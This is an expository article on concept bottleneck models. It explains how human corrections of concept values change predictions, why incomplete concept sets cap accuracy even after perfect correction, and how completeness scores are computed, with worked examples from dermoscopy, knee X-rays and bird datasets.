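# Incomplete concept sets and the limits of correcting a model through its concepts

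## How concept bottleneck models work and how people correct them

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that makes each prediction in two steps. It first estimates concepts, which are features that a person can name and check, and then computes its answer, called the label, from those estimates. A conventional neural network goes straight from input to label, which is why researchers call it a black-box model. A doctor who disagrees with such a network's diagnosis can overrule it but cannot point to the observation it got wrong, as they could with a concept bottleneck model.

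Computer-vision researchers were using this design around 2009, before it had its current name, to recognise faces and animals from named attributes. End-to-end networks soon became more accurate than those systems. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt the idea with modern networks, and work on it has grown quickly since. The survey *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) includes two papers from 2020 and fifty from 2025.

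Skin cancer is a convenient running example, and *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) also opens with it. A dermatologist who suspects melanoma examines the lesion for particular structures, such as streaks (lines that run outward at the lesion's edge), dots (small specks of pigment) and globules (larger, rounder specks). According to *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2020), regular forms of these structures suggest a benign lesion and irregular forms suggest melanoma. Derm7pt, a public collection of 2,022 images, has expert labels for seven such structures, which *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) lists as pigment network, vascular structures, pigmentation, regression structures, blue-whitish veil, streaks, and dots and globules.

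The first part of the model, the concept predictor, is usually a large image network. It takes the image x and returns one score per concept, ĉ = g(x). The second part, the label predictor, takes those scores and returns the label, ŷ = f(ĉ). It is usually small, often a single linear layer, so that people can see how much weight it gives each concept. The label predictor receives only the seven scores and never the image, so the design assumes, as Knab and colleagues point out, that the concepts hold everything in the image that matters for the label.

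### What the model learns from

Each training example consists of an image, its label, and the true value of every concept for that image. After training, the model needs only the image. The concept values are the expensive part, since m concepts mean m times the annotation cost, as Skirzyński and colleagues put it. Radiologists supplied the values for knee X-rays, and crowdworkers supplied them for bird photographs. In some recent work, no person supplies them. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) ran some of their experiments on concepts generated by the language model GPT-3, and they obtained the values from CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a phrase.

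The label predictor can receive concept scores in soft or hard form. Soft concepts keep their graded values, so a score of 0.7 for irregular dots stays 0.7. Hard concepts are converted to yes or no, usually with a cut at 0.5, so 0.7 becomes 1. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that models with hard concepts can start out with a higher error, as one would expect when the label predictor receives less information. Some of the extra information in soft scores is leakage, meaning information beyond the true value of the concept.

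Developers also have a choice in how to train the two parts. In independent training, the concept predictor learns from images and true concepts, while the label predictor learns separately from true concepts and labels; the two meet only at test time. In sequential training the concept predictor comes first, and the label predictor then learns from its output, mistakes included. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

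L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ_j L_Cj(g_j(x), c_j).

The first term penalises wrong labels, the second penalises wrong concepts, and λ sets the weight of the second relative to the first. When λ is near zero, concept errors have almost no effect on training and the model becomes a black box, while a very large λ makes it behave like a sequential model.

The choice of training method affects how well corrections work. An independently trained label predictor is trained only on true concept values, which are what a person supplies when making corrections. Sequential and joint training adapt the label predictor to the concept predictor's output, which tends to improve predictions when nobody intervenes but make corrections less effective.

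### One correction, step by step

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the label predictor uses only two concepts and computes the probability of melanoma as σ(−2 + 2.5s + 2d), where s is the score for irregular streaks and d is the score for irregular dots. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

1. The concept predictor processes the image and returns s = 0.1 and d = 0.7.
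2. The sum comes to −0.35 and the probability to 0.41, so the model reports a benign lesion.
3. A dermatologist reads the two scores next to the image, sees irregular streaks that the concept predictor missed, and sets s to 1.
4. The label predictor runs again. The sum is now 1.9, the probability is 0.87, and the model reports melanoma.

The dermatologist did not need to know the model's weights or be sure of the diagnosis to correct the score. The correction did not change the model, so the next lesion with faint streaks will probably get the same wrong score.

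Researchers call any such replacement a concept intervention. It is a correction only when the new value is true. A doctor may be mistaken, or may set the streaks to zero on purpose to test whether the diagnosis depends on them. Some label predictors take raw, unbounded scores, so there is no obvious value to enter for "present". In these cases, Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the scores from the training data for a present concept and the 5th percentile for an absent one.

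They also distinguish changing a value inside the model from changing the patient's condition. If swelling accompanies arthritis but doesn't cause it, entering the true value for swelling can still improve the model's arthritis grade, even though making a knee swell would not cause arthritis.

### Drawing and reading an intervention curve

One corrected diagnosis is little evidence that corrections help in general, so researchers plot label accuracy against the number of concepts corrected. They take a test set for which they already have the true concept values and record the accuracy with no corrections. Then they replace one predicted concept value per image with the true one, rerun the label predictor, and record the accuracy again, repeating this until every concept has its true value. These corrections are simulated by a program that looks up the true values, without a doctor or birdwatcher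 taking part. When several concepts answer the same question, such as black wing, red wing and brown wing, the program often corrects the whole group at once. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a typical procedure, correcting randomly chosen groups and averaging the results over five runs.

The left end of the curve shows the model's unaided accuracy, and the slope shows how much accuracy changes with each correction. The right end shows the accuracy when every concept has its true value. Correcting named concepts cannot remove any error that remains there. A flat curve means either that there was little to correct or that the label predictor hardly responds to the values people supply. A falling curve means that true values make the predictions worse. Laguna and colleagues summarize the effect of corrections in a single number called intervenability, which is the expected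 drop in prediction loss, E[L(f(ĉ), y) − L(f(c′), y)], when supplied values c′ replace the predicted values ĉ.

How quickly the error falls depends heavily on the order of correction. On bird photographs, Shin and colleagues had to correct 43 concepts in random order to halve the error, but only 12 when they began with the concepts whose scores were most uncertain. The error that remains after every concept is corrected does not depend on the order, so it is a more useful measure of what correction can achieve in principle. It varies a great deal between tasks. In the same study, correcting every concept reduced the error to zero on the bird photographs but left it at around 29% on SkinCon, a set of skin-disease images.

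More recent medical models show similarly mixed results. *Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis* (2026) reports that correcting 18 concepts raised diagnostic accuracy by 8.8 points, to 82.8%, and that entering wrong concept values made the diagnoses worse. These results show that the concepts influence the diagnosis, but about one diagnosis in six was still wrong after the 18 corrections.

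### Knee X-rays and bird photographs

The hope that correcting concepts repairs predictions comes largely from two experiments by Koh and colleagues. One used 36,369 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of patients who have knee arthritis or may develop it. The task was to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3, and the concepts were ten features that radiologists had graded, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

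The other experiment used CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, each labeled with 312 yes-or-no attributes (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011, *Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011*). The attribute labels are noisy, because one crowdworker may call a belly red where another calls it reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crow photographs are labeled as having black wings, all of them get that label. They then dropped every attribute that fewer than ten species have, which left 112 concepts. Most later work on CUB keeps this version.

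The errors below are on held-out data, before any correction. The knee error is the root mean square error (RMSE), roughly the typical distance from the true grade.

| Model | Knee X-rays (RMSE in grades) | Birds (share of species wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Black-box | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not worsen performance on the knee task, but it lowered accuracy on the bird task by between two and seven percentage points. Supplying the true values of two of the ten knee concepts cut the RMSE from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues read this as a hint that a radiologist working with a model might outperform either one alone, and added that showing it would take careful studies with people. Corrections also raised accuracy substantially on the bird task, although a large gain required correcting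 several groups of concepts. Koh and colleagues had picked the groups at random, and many were probably irrelevant to the bird in question. After correction, the independent models did best on both tasks.

However, one joint model, trained with λ = 0.01, which weighted the label far more heavily than the concepts, did slightly worse on the knee task when true concept values replaced its predicted ones.

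Both tasks were favourable test cases. Radiologists use those same features to assign the knee grade. On CUB, the majority vote gives all birds of a species the same concept values. The 112 concepts therefore fully describe each species, as Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*. The vote also means that a "correction" can be wrong for the bird in the picture. For example, Shin and colleagues point out that most photographs of black terns show black underparts and a minority show white ones, yet the vote records black for all of them. Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic, since real experts make mistakes and birds of the same species differ. Neither experiment tested what happens when the concept list lacks information needed to predict the label.

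### Incomplete concept sets

A concept set is incomplete when it leaves out information that the label depends on. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a model without the concept "scales", which will struggle to tell reptiles from other animals however well it recognises stripes and fur.

To study incomplete concept sets in a controlled way, researchers take a complete dataset and hide most of its concepts. For CUB, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues kept 7 of the 28 attribute groups, chosen at random: bill shape, bill length, bill colour, head pattern, breast colour, wing shape and tail pattern. These groups contain 22 concepts, none of which describes wing colour. They did the same with AwA2 (Animals with Attributes 2), which *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) introduced with 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal and 85 attributes.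 As in CUB, all animals of the same kind have the same attribute values. They kept nine attributes: black, gray, stripes, hairless, flippers, paws, plains, fierce and solitary. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still reduces CUB to 22 concepts and AwA2 to 9.

Much of the evidence in this field comes from these two datasets. Of 123 papers that Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed, 72 used CUB and 22 used AwA2. Removing concepts at random doesn't represent real omissions well, because a real list is more likely to lack concepts that were costly to label, hard to name or rare.

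Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept sets outside such benchmarks are usually incomplete. One reason is that adding a concept takes a lot of expert work. An expert would have to go back through all 2,022 images in Derm7pt to add an eighth concept. The other reason is that nobody can list in advance every feature that will turn out to matter. For example, the seven structures of Derm7pt do not include the number of colours in a lesion, but *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* treats three or more colours as a separate concept.

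A model may leave out concepts even when experts have labeled them. Koh and colleagues dropped eight of the 18 graded features in the knee data, including cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training data. The concept predictor had too few examples to learn from, and keeping such rare features made the model's severity grades less accurate. A radiologist who spots a cyst on the X-ray therefore has no cyst concept to correct.

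## Why some errors survive perfect correction

If a knee's severity grade depends on a cyst and the model has no concept for cysts, correcting all ten of its concepts may still leave the grade wrong. We can work out how much such gaps can reduce accuracy with a short argument about cases that share the same concept values.

### The correction ceiling

A case's concept profile is the full list of its true concept values. In the design Koh and colleagues introduced, the prediction depends on the image only through the concept scores, so once a person has corrected every concept, the label predictor receives only the profile. Two lesions with the same profile therefore get the same diagnosis, and if one is a melanoma and the other is benign, the model must be wrong about one of them.

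The best a label predictor can do is to give each profile its most common label. If it answers y for profile c, it is right with probability P(y | c), which cannot exceed the largest of these probabilities for that profile. Averaging over all profiles gives the correction ceiling:

A* = Σ_c P(c) · max_y P(y | c).

This argument holds for any label predictor, so a larger network does not raise the maximum accuracy. A better concept predictor does not raise it either, because the corrections have already replaced its output. Choosing between labels at random also doesn't help, since a random choice is right at most as often as the best single label. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) applies the same reasoning to lists of if-then rules under the name "equivalent points bound".

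The ceiling limits a model's accuracy after every concept has been corrected, but accuracy can be higher before any correction. Soft scores may differ between two lesions with the same true profile, and a label predictor can use this extra information, known as leakage, until someone replaces the scores with the true values. The ceiling does not apply to models with a residual pathway, because their label predictor receives more than the profile.

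Take 1,000 lesions, again with invented numbers, and a model with only two concepts.

| Irregular streaks | Irregular dots | Lesions | Melanomas | Correct at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 200 | 180 | 180 |
| Yes | No | 200 | 120 | 120 |
| No | Yes | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| No | No | 400 | 20 | 380 |

The last column adds up to 820, so the ceiling is 82%. Even with perfect concept values, the model misses 80 melanomas and raises 100 false alarms.

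Suppose the model gets 74% right before any correction and 82% right after perfect correction, and that the best possible use of the whole image would get 90% right. Correction can then add at most 8 points. Another 8 points depend on factors that are visible in the image but not named as concepts, such as the number of colours in the lesion. No method can recover the remaining 10 points from the image. Some of those labels may be wrong, and some diagnoses may depend on things a photograph doesn't show, such as how fast the lesion has grown.

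### Two definitions of an incomplete concept set

Researchers use two formal definitions of incompleteness, which treat label noise differently. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept set as incomplete when H(Y | C) > 0, where the conditional entropy H(Y | C) is the uncertainty about the label Y that remains when all the concept values C are known. This entropy is zero only if every profile has a single possible label, so a concept set is incomplete under this definition exactly when the correction ceiling is below 100%.

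Espinosa Zarlenga instead calls a set complete when I(Y; X | C) is close to zero. This is the conditional mutual information, or how much the image X would reduce the uncertainty that the concepts leave. A simple identity connects the two:

H(Y | C) = I(Y; X | C) + H(Y | X, C).

The last term is the uncertainty that remains when both the image and the concepts are known. Since it cannot be negative, a set that is incomplete by Espinosa Zarlenga's definition is also incomplete by the one Verghese and colleagues use, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose seven concepts fully determine the diagnosis, but a clerk records one diagnosis in ten wrongly and at random. Every profile then contains both labels, H(Y | C) is about 0.47 bits, and the ceiling is 90%. The image gives no information about the clerk's mistakes, so I(Y; X | C) is zero. A developer who relied on the entropy alone might look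 for an eighth concept that does not exist.

Whether this matters depends on a paper's other assumptions. Verghese and colleagues treat the label as a function of known and unknown concepts, and assume that an ideal model could read both from the image. That rules out label noise, so the two definitions coincide. Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues (2026) present *ReCAP*, a method that consults concepts one at a time before making a diagnosis. They assume instead that P(y | x) = P(y | c*(x)), where c*(x) stands for the true concepts of image x. This makes I(Y; X | C) zero, so the image holds no information about the label beyond its true concepts. Labels can still be ambiguous, and Nahiduzzaman and colleagues distinguish this ambiguity from the information that an imperfect concept predictor loses. Under their assumption, correction could restore the lost information but could not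 resolve the ambiguity.

Missing information does not always lower accuracy. Suppose the model in the 1,000-lesion example has only the streaks and not the dots. Of the 400 lesions with irregular streaks, 300 are melanomas, and of the 600 without, 80 are. The best rule gets 300 + 520 = 820 right, so the accuracy ceiling is still 82%. But the remaining uncertainty rises from 0.58 to 0.66 bits, because the dots changed how confident the model should be, though never which diagnosis was more likely. A doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy would want that information, even though losing it doesn't change the accuracy ceiling.

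The ceiling by itself also doesn't reveal whether more concepts would help. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, worked this out exactly for a simplified model in which concepts follow a normal distribution and the label depends on whether a weighted sum of them, plus noise, exceeds zero. In simplified notation, their ceiling is

A* = 1/2 + (1/π) · arctan √(S / (U + N)).

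S is the strength of the signal that the known concepts supply, U is the strength of the unnamed signal they miss, and N is the label noise. The accuracy ceiling depends on U and N only through their sum. When S = 1 and U + N = 1, the ceiling is 75%. If that sum is all unnamed signal, naming the missing concepts would raise accuracy to 100%, but if it is all noise, naming more concepts would not raise accuracy at all.

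In the formula, S includes the part of the unnamed signal that the known concepts can stand in for. If an unlisted feature nearly always accompanies irregular streaks, the streaks carry most of its information, and leaving it out does little harm. But if the unlisted feature indicates a benign lesion, its correlation with the streaks makes them weaker evidence of melanoma.

### Which errors a correction reaches

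An error that a model makes can have four causes, and entering true concept values removes only one of them.

| Cause | Do true concept values remove the error? | What else might |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong concept value | Yes, if the label predictor responds properly | A better concept predictor |
| Badly fitted label predictor | Not reliably | Refitting it on true concept values |
| Unnamed factor | No | Naming the factor, or a residual pathway |
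| Label noise | No | Checking the label again |

With a fully annotated test set, a researcher can do part of the sorting mechanically by entering all the true concept values and rerunning the label predictor. If the prediction becomes right, a wrong concept value caused the error. If it stays wrong, the researcher can compare it with the most common label for that profile. A mismatch points to a badly fitted label predictor. A match means the case is in the minority for its profile because of an unnamed factor or label noise, and the researcher cannot tell which from the concept values.

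A badly fitted label predictor keeps the intervention curve below the ceiling. Suppose the label predictor in the example calls all 200 lesions with irregular streaks and no irregular dots benign, although 120 of them are melanomas. It then gets 80 right instead of 120, and the curve ends at 78% rather than 82%. Refitting would recover those 4 points without any new concept. The 29% error that remained on SkinCon after full correction could therefore come from the label predictor, unnamed factors, label noise, or a mixture of these.

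The 8 correctable points in the example are also a net figure. Some diagnoses are right only because two mistakes cancel, and correcting the concepts can make those diagnoses wrong. Across five medical datasets, Nahiduzzaman and colleagues found that 27.1% of the strongest earlier method's correct diagnoses rested on at least one wrongly predicted concept. They did not test how many of those diagnoses would change after correction.

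On real data nobody knows the true rule behind the labels, so the cleanest evidence on omitted concepts comes from an artificial task. Skirzyński and colleagues drew pictures of fictional robots and wrote the rule that sorts them into two types. The rule depends partly on whether a robot's feet are pointy or flat. In one version of the task, the model got six specific foot shapes as concepts instead of this one. These were the shapes an annotator would have noticed in the training pictures, but 40% of the test robots had other shapes. For those robots, the correct value of all six foot concepts is "no", so the profile doesn't show whether the feet are pointy.

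With every concept corrected, the model classified 77% of these robots correctly and 92% of the rest. A model with the complete concept list reached 91% and 93% on the same two groups. The omission therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 points, and only on the robots it affected. The errors that remained with the complete list must come from the label predictor or from randomness in the labels, since no concept was missing.

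### Forcing the label, and knowing more than the image

A person who already knows the correct label can make the model output it by entering false concept values. For example, a dermatologist may know that a lesion is a melanoma although it has neither irregular streaks nor irregular dots. If the dermatologist enters "irregular streaks" anyway, the model reports melanoma. Doing this whenever the model is wrong raises accuracy to 100%, as long as some combination of values produces each label.

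A dermatologist who records streaks that the lesion doesn't have, so that the model gives the right diagnosis, is overriding the model rather than correcting it. The dermatologist had to know the diagnosis already, so the model contributed nothing. Overruling a black-box model would have the same effect without leaving a false record. A practical test for a correction is whether a person who didn't know the diagnosis would have entered the same value.

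A more serious objection to the 90% figure in the example is that people often know things the image doesn't show. A dermatologist may have felt the lesion or seen it under better light. The three-way split assumed that a perfect reader could get every concept value from the image, in which case the concepts cannot hold more information about the label than the image does. Espinosa Zarlenga describes concept interventions as hints as well as repairs, for instance when a radiologist tells the model about bone spurs before it processes the X-ray.

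In the robot experiment, for example, the model was 92% accurate with the complete concept list and every concept corrected, while a black-box network working from the pictures reached 88%. One of the concepts was whether the robot has knees, and the concept predictor was no better than chance at detecting them in the pictures. A person who supplies the true value gives the model information it could not get from the pictures. The comparison doesn't prove that the pixels lack this information, since a better network might find it, but for the models in this experiment the effect is the same as if they did.

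The ceiling A* stays the same under this objection, because it depends only on how well the true concept values predict the label, wherever a person got those values. But the ceiling can be higher than the best image-only accuracy, so that accuracy no longer works as the upper reference point. The best accuracy from the image and the true concept values together is a better reference.

On CUB, the extra knowledge comes from the majority vote within each species. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the voted values match the annotations of the individual photographs in only about 82% of cases. No two species share a profile, so the voted values determine the species, as in a lookup table, and the ceiling is 100%.

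When they trained classifiers on the annotations of the individual photographs instead, the best one reached 37.5%. They say this is not a strict upper bound, since those annotations are noisy. A fitted classifier may also fall short of the best possible rule. Even so, the large gap between 37.5% and 100% comes entirely from whether one accepts the species-wide values or the individual annotations as true. A birdwatcher looking at one photograph could supply the species-wide values only after recognising the species. Many simulated corrections on CUB are therefore more like the dermatologist's override than they appear.

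### Conflicting diagnoses in Derm7pt

Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro (2026), in *Concept Inconsistency in Dermoscopic Concept Bottleneck Models*, computed the ceiling for a real medical dataset. They used the 1,011 dermoscopic images in Derm7pt and asked how well the seven expert-labeled structures separate melanoma from everything else.

The method comes from rough set theory, a branch of mathematics for data in which the recorded attributes don't always determine the answer. Two images are indiscernible if they agree on all seven structures. Each group of indiscernible images is a concept profile, and Derm7pt has 305 of them. This is more than the 128 that seven yes-or-no concepts would allow because most of the structures have more than two values; streaks, for example, can be absent, regular or irregular. A profile is consistent if all its images have the same diagnosis. The images in consistent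 profiles form the positive region, and those in conflicting profiles form the boundary region.

Of the 305 profiles, 50 are in conflict. They contain 306 images (30.3% of the total), which form the boundary region. The other 705 images form the positive region, and a classifier that uses only the seven structures can get all of them right. In the boundary region, it can at best choose the more common diagnosis for each profile, which gets 226 of the 306 right. Its maximum accuracy is therefore (705 + 226) / 1,011 = 92.1%. For comparison, labeling every lesion as not melanoma would score 75.1%.

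More than half of the melanomas (136 of 252), the cases that matter most, share a profile with at least one lesion that is not a melanoma. In nine of the 50 conflicting profiles, the two diagnoses are equally common, so the structures give no basis for choosing between them.

On this dataset, no model with hard concepts can exceed 92.1% when it receives the recorded concept values, which is the case that matters for correction. Nápoles and colleagues apply this limit to all models with hard concepts, but a model running on its own predictions could exceed it. If two images have the same recorded profile but different diagnoses, such a model can misread one of them, give the two images different concept values, and so diagnose both correctly.

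The figure also overstates the accuracy to expect on new patients, because the rule takes each profile's most common diagnosis from the same images it then classifies. If a profile occurs only once, the rule is always counted as correct on that image. Suppose that lesions with some profile have a one-in-four chance of being melanoma, so the best rule is right 75% of the time. With one such image in the dataset, the measured accuracy is 100%. With two, the diagnoses match 62.5% of the time, which makes the profile look consistent, and the measured accuracy averages 81%.

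*Classification and Error Estimation for Discrete Data* (Braga-Neto, 2009) reviews this majority-vote rule, which is standard in genetics. On average, the rule's error on the data used to build it is lower than the error the best possible rule would have on new cases, and the gap widens as the number of profiles grows relative to the number of cases. Estimates of H(Y | C) from the same counts have the same weakness. *SENECA* (2026) explains that entropies calculated from observed frequencies tend to be too low when a sample misses some possible values.

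Derm7pt has many profiles for its number of images. The 255 consistent profiles contain 2.8 images on average, and the 50 conflicting ones contain 6.1. Some of the consistent profiles probably look consistent only because they contain so few images. Nápoles and colleagues do not report how many profiles contain only one image, so the size of this bias is unknown. Errors in the recorded concepts or diagnoses could have the opposite effect by creating false conflicts.

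A conflict between two images doesn't show what caused it. The list may lack a concept that would separate them, one of the diagnoses may be wrong, or the concepts may have been recorded incorrectly. Incorrect recording may explain one pair of images in the dataset. Both are recorded as having hairpin-shaped blood vessels and none of the other six structures, but one is a melanoma and the other is a seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. When Nápoles and colleagues looked at the pictures again, they judged that the melanoma had irregular vessels and irregular pigmentation, while the keratosis had hairpin vessels and regular pigmentation. If dermatologists confirm this, the seven concepts were enough to distinguish this pair, and the mistake was in recording them.

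Expert disagreement makes such recording errors plausible. Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues (2022), in *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers*, note that dermoscopy can be considered subjective and too dependent on the observer. In *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features*, experts agreed least on dots and globules in their initial annotations. In Derm7pt, irregular dots and globules appear in 79% of the images with conflicting profiles but in only 29% of the others. This is weak evidence of recording errors, because irregular globules may really occur in both melanomas and harmless moles, and a common feature produces larger profiles, which have more chances to contain a conflict.

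Nápoles and colleagues' main remedy is to remove all 306 images. This raises the counted ceiling to 100% but also removes more than half the melanomas. The test set is cleaner, but lesions with those profiles will still appear in clinics. To find out why their diagnoses conflict, dermatologists would need to re-examine the images and probably the tissue samples.

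## Measuring how much of the label a concept set captures

The ceiling for Derm7pt is 92.1%, and labeling every lesion as not melanoma already gets 75.1% right. A ceiling is hard to interpret without knowing the accuracy of guessing and the accuracy a model with no concept layer could reach. The completeness score combines these numbers. It subtracts chance accuracy from both the accuracy recoverable from the concepts and the full model's accuracy, then divides the first result by the second.

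### The completeness score

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed the score as a way to explain a network that somebody has already trained from input to label. They split the network f into two parts. The lower part, φ, turns the input x into a list of numbers called activations, and the upper part, h, turns the activations into a probability for each label. A concept is a direction in the space of activations, and an image scores highly on a concept when its activations point that way. The scores for all m concepts together form v(x). In slightly simplified notation, the completeness score is

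η = ( sup_g P[y = argmax h(g(v(x)))] − a_r ) / ( P[y = argmax f(x)] − a_r ).

Here y is the true label, and argmax picks the label with the highest probability, so the first term of the denominator is the full network's accuracy on validation data. The map g converts concept scores back into activations, sup_g gives the best accuracy that any such map allows, and a_r is the accuracy of random guessing. The ratio is 1 when the concept scores allow the network's full accuracy and 0 when they allow nothing better than random guessing.

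Nobody can try every possible g, so Yeh and colleagues train one, a two-layer network with 500 hidden units. They adjust g by gradient descent until h gives the correct labels high probability, and they leave h unchanged.

They could have trained a new classifier directly on the concept scores. They give two reasons for going back through h instead: the result then reflects the architecture and weights of the network under study, and training takes less computation because only g has to be trained. In principle, going through h does not limit accuracy, because an unrestricted g could produce whatever activations make h output the desired label, much as a dermatologist can force a diagnosis by entering false concept values. With a small g, going through h may affect accuracy.

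For hard concepts with known true values, there is no need to train anything, because the best accuracy is the correction ceiling and one can count it. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, proved a formula for the case of one yes-or-no concept c and two labels, coded as +1 and −1:

best accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 · Σ_ℓ |E[label | c = ℓ]| · P(c = ℓ).

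In the lesion example, 300 of the 400 lesions with irregular streaks are melanomas, so the average label in that group is 0.5. Of the 600 lesions without streaks, 80 are melanomas, so the average is −0.73. The formula gives 1/2 + 1/2 · (0.5 · 0.4 + 0.73 · 0.6) = 0.82, which matches the result from counting profiles.

### Choosing the baseline

Suppose a black-box network reaches the best possible accuracy on the lesion images, 90%, and the best accuracy achievable from the two named concepts is 82%. With a baseline of 50%, the accuracy of a coin toss between two diagnoses, the completeness score is (82 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.80. But 62% of the lesions are benign, so a model that always answers "benign" is right 62% of the time. With that baseline, the score falls to (82 − 62) / (90 − 62) = 0.71.

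The majority baseline is the better choice here. With a 50% baseline, an empty concept list would score (62 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.30, because the label predictor can always give the most common answer. The problem grows as one label becomes more common. If we measure the Derm7pt ceiling against perfect accuracy, the score is 0.84 with a 50% baseline and 0.68 with the majority baseline of 75.1%. Papers that report a completeness score without its baseline are therefore hard to compare.

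### Explaining a model and explaining a dataset

The original formula compares predictions with the true label, although its purpose is to explain a network. If the network is wrong on 10% of cases and predictions made from a set of concepts are also wrong on 10%, the set gets a score of 1, even if the errors fall on different cases. Feng and colleagues therefore replace the true label with the network's own output. They give the example of a model that decides on loans, where whether an applicant later repaid is irrelevant to how much the applicant's profession affects the model.

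Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, also measure agreement with the network. Their completeness error is the smallest root mean square difference between the network's outputs and any function of the concepts. They prove an upper limit on this error that doesn't require finding the best function. Suppose a decoder reconstructs the activations from the concepts with an average error RE, and the upper part of the network magnifies changes in its input by at most a factor L. The completeness error is then at most L · RE. A small reconstruction error therefore guarantees that little is missing. Little may be missing even when the reconstruction error is large, because the concepts may have dropped only activations that the network never uses.

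Someone who wants to correct predictions needs to know how well the concepts determine the label, regardless of the network. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a version of the score for this purpose, which replaces the network's prediction with the label. The accuracy in the denominator then becomes 100%. For the lesions, with chance at 50%, the score drops from 0.80 to (82 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.64. Part of the shortfall comes from the ten points that no method can recover from the image, not from the concept list.

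The difference matters when the network is mediocre. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of restaurant reviews, has labels for four concepts: food, service, ambiance and noise. It reports completeness scores above 0.9 for every model tested, but those models predicted the correct rating, from one to five stars, only 60% to 75% of the time. For a model with 70% accuracy, where chance is 20%, a completeness of 0.9 corresponds to 65% accuracy, so the concepts account for most of what the model can do but still leave about a third of the ratings wrong.

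High scores are also easier to reach when the concepts nearly restate the label. Yeh and colleagues explained a classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative with 90% accuracy. An algorithm found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97. The phrases closest to two of the concepts were mostly negative, with "worst" and "awful" among the most frequent words, and those closest to the other two were mostly positive.

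### What one missing concept can cost

Yeh and colleagues give an example in which leaving out one concept makes the rest useless for predicting the label. The label depends on whether an odd or even number of m features are present (their XOR), and each feature is present half the time, independently of the others. With all m features as concepts, the label is certain and the completeness score is 1. Without one of them, both labels are equally likely whatever the values of the rest, so accuracy is 50% and the score is 0.

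This complicates Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar's advice to label more concepts when the score is too low. Someone who built up the XOR list one concept at a time would see no improvement until the last one, so a new concept that leaves the score unchanged may still be necessary.

The lesion example shows the reverse. The dots alone allow 70% accuracy, against 62% for always answering "benign", yet dropping them leaves the ceiling at 82% and the completeness score unchanged because the streaks are already on the list. A concept's contribution therefore depends on which other concepts are present.

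Yeh and colleagues divide the credit using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. A concept's share, which they call ConceptSHAP, is the rise in completeness from adding it, averaged over every order in which the concepts could be added. With the majority baseline, the streaks get 0.57 and the dots 0.14, which add up to the total of 0.71. With a 50% baseline, the shares would add up to only 0.50 instead of 0.80, because the empty list already scores 0.30.

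### Classifiers trained on true concepts

A simpler test, which leaves out the network, is to train a classifier on the true concept values and measure how often it predicts the label correctly on new cases. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* includes this test for CUB and AwA2, using both the full and shortened concept lists. The table compares the results with those of a black-box network and a hard-concept model before any correction.

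| Dataset | Concepts | Classifier on true concepts | Black-box network | Hard-concept model, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 112 | 100% | 68.6% | 69.6% |
| CUB | 22 | 84.9% | 64.8% | 47.9% |
| AwA2 | 85 | 100% | 92.9% | 92.3% |
| AwA2 | 9 | 76.2% | 92.5% | 68.2% |

The black-box results differ slightly between the long and short lists, probably because that network had a smaller hidden layer when there were fewer concepts.

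Both shortened lists are incomplete, but accuracy with the 22 true concepts on CUB is 20 points above the black-box network's, while accuracy with the nine true concepts on AwA2 is 16 points below it. Correction on AwA2 could therefore raise a model's accuracy from 68.2% to only about 76%, while a network without concepts reaches 92.5%. The paper's own model, which has a residual pathway, reaches 91.8% before any correction. The completeness formula gives scores of 1.31 for CUB and 0.82 for AwA2 from these figures, with chance at one in 200 species and one in 50 animals.

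A score above 1 is valid and means that the true concepts predict the label better than the comparison network does. Distinguishing 200 bird species in photographs is harder for that network than telling a zebra from a whale, so the score can rise because the concept list is good or because the network is poor. The two accuracies are more useful than their ratio for deciding whether people should correct concepts at all.

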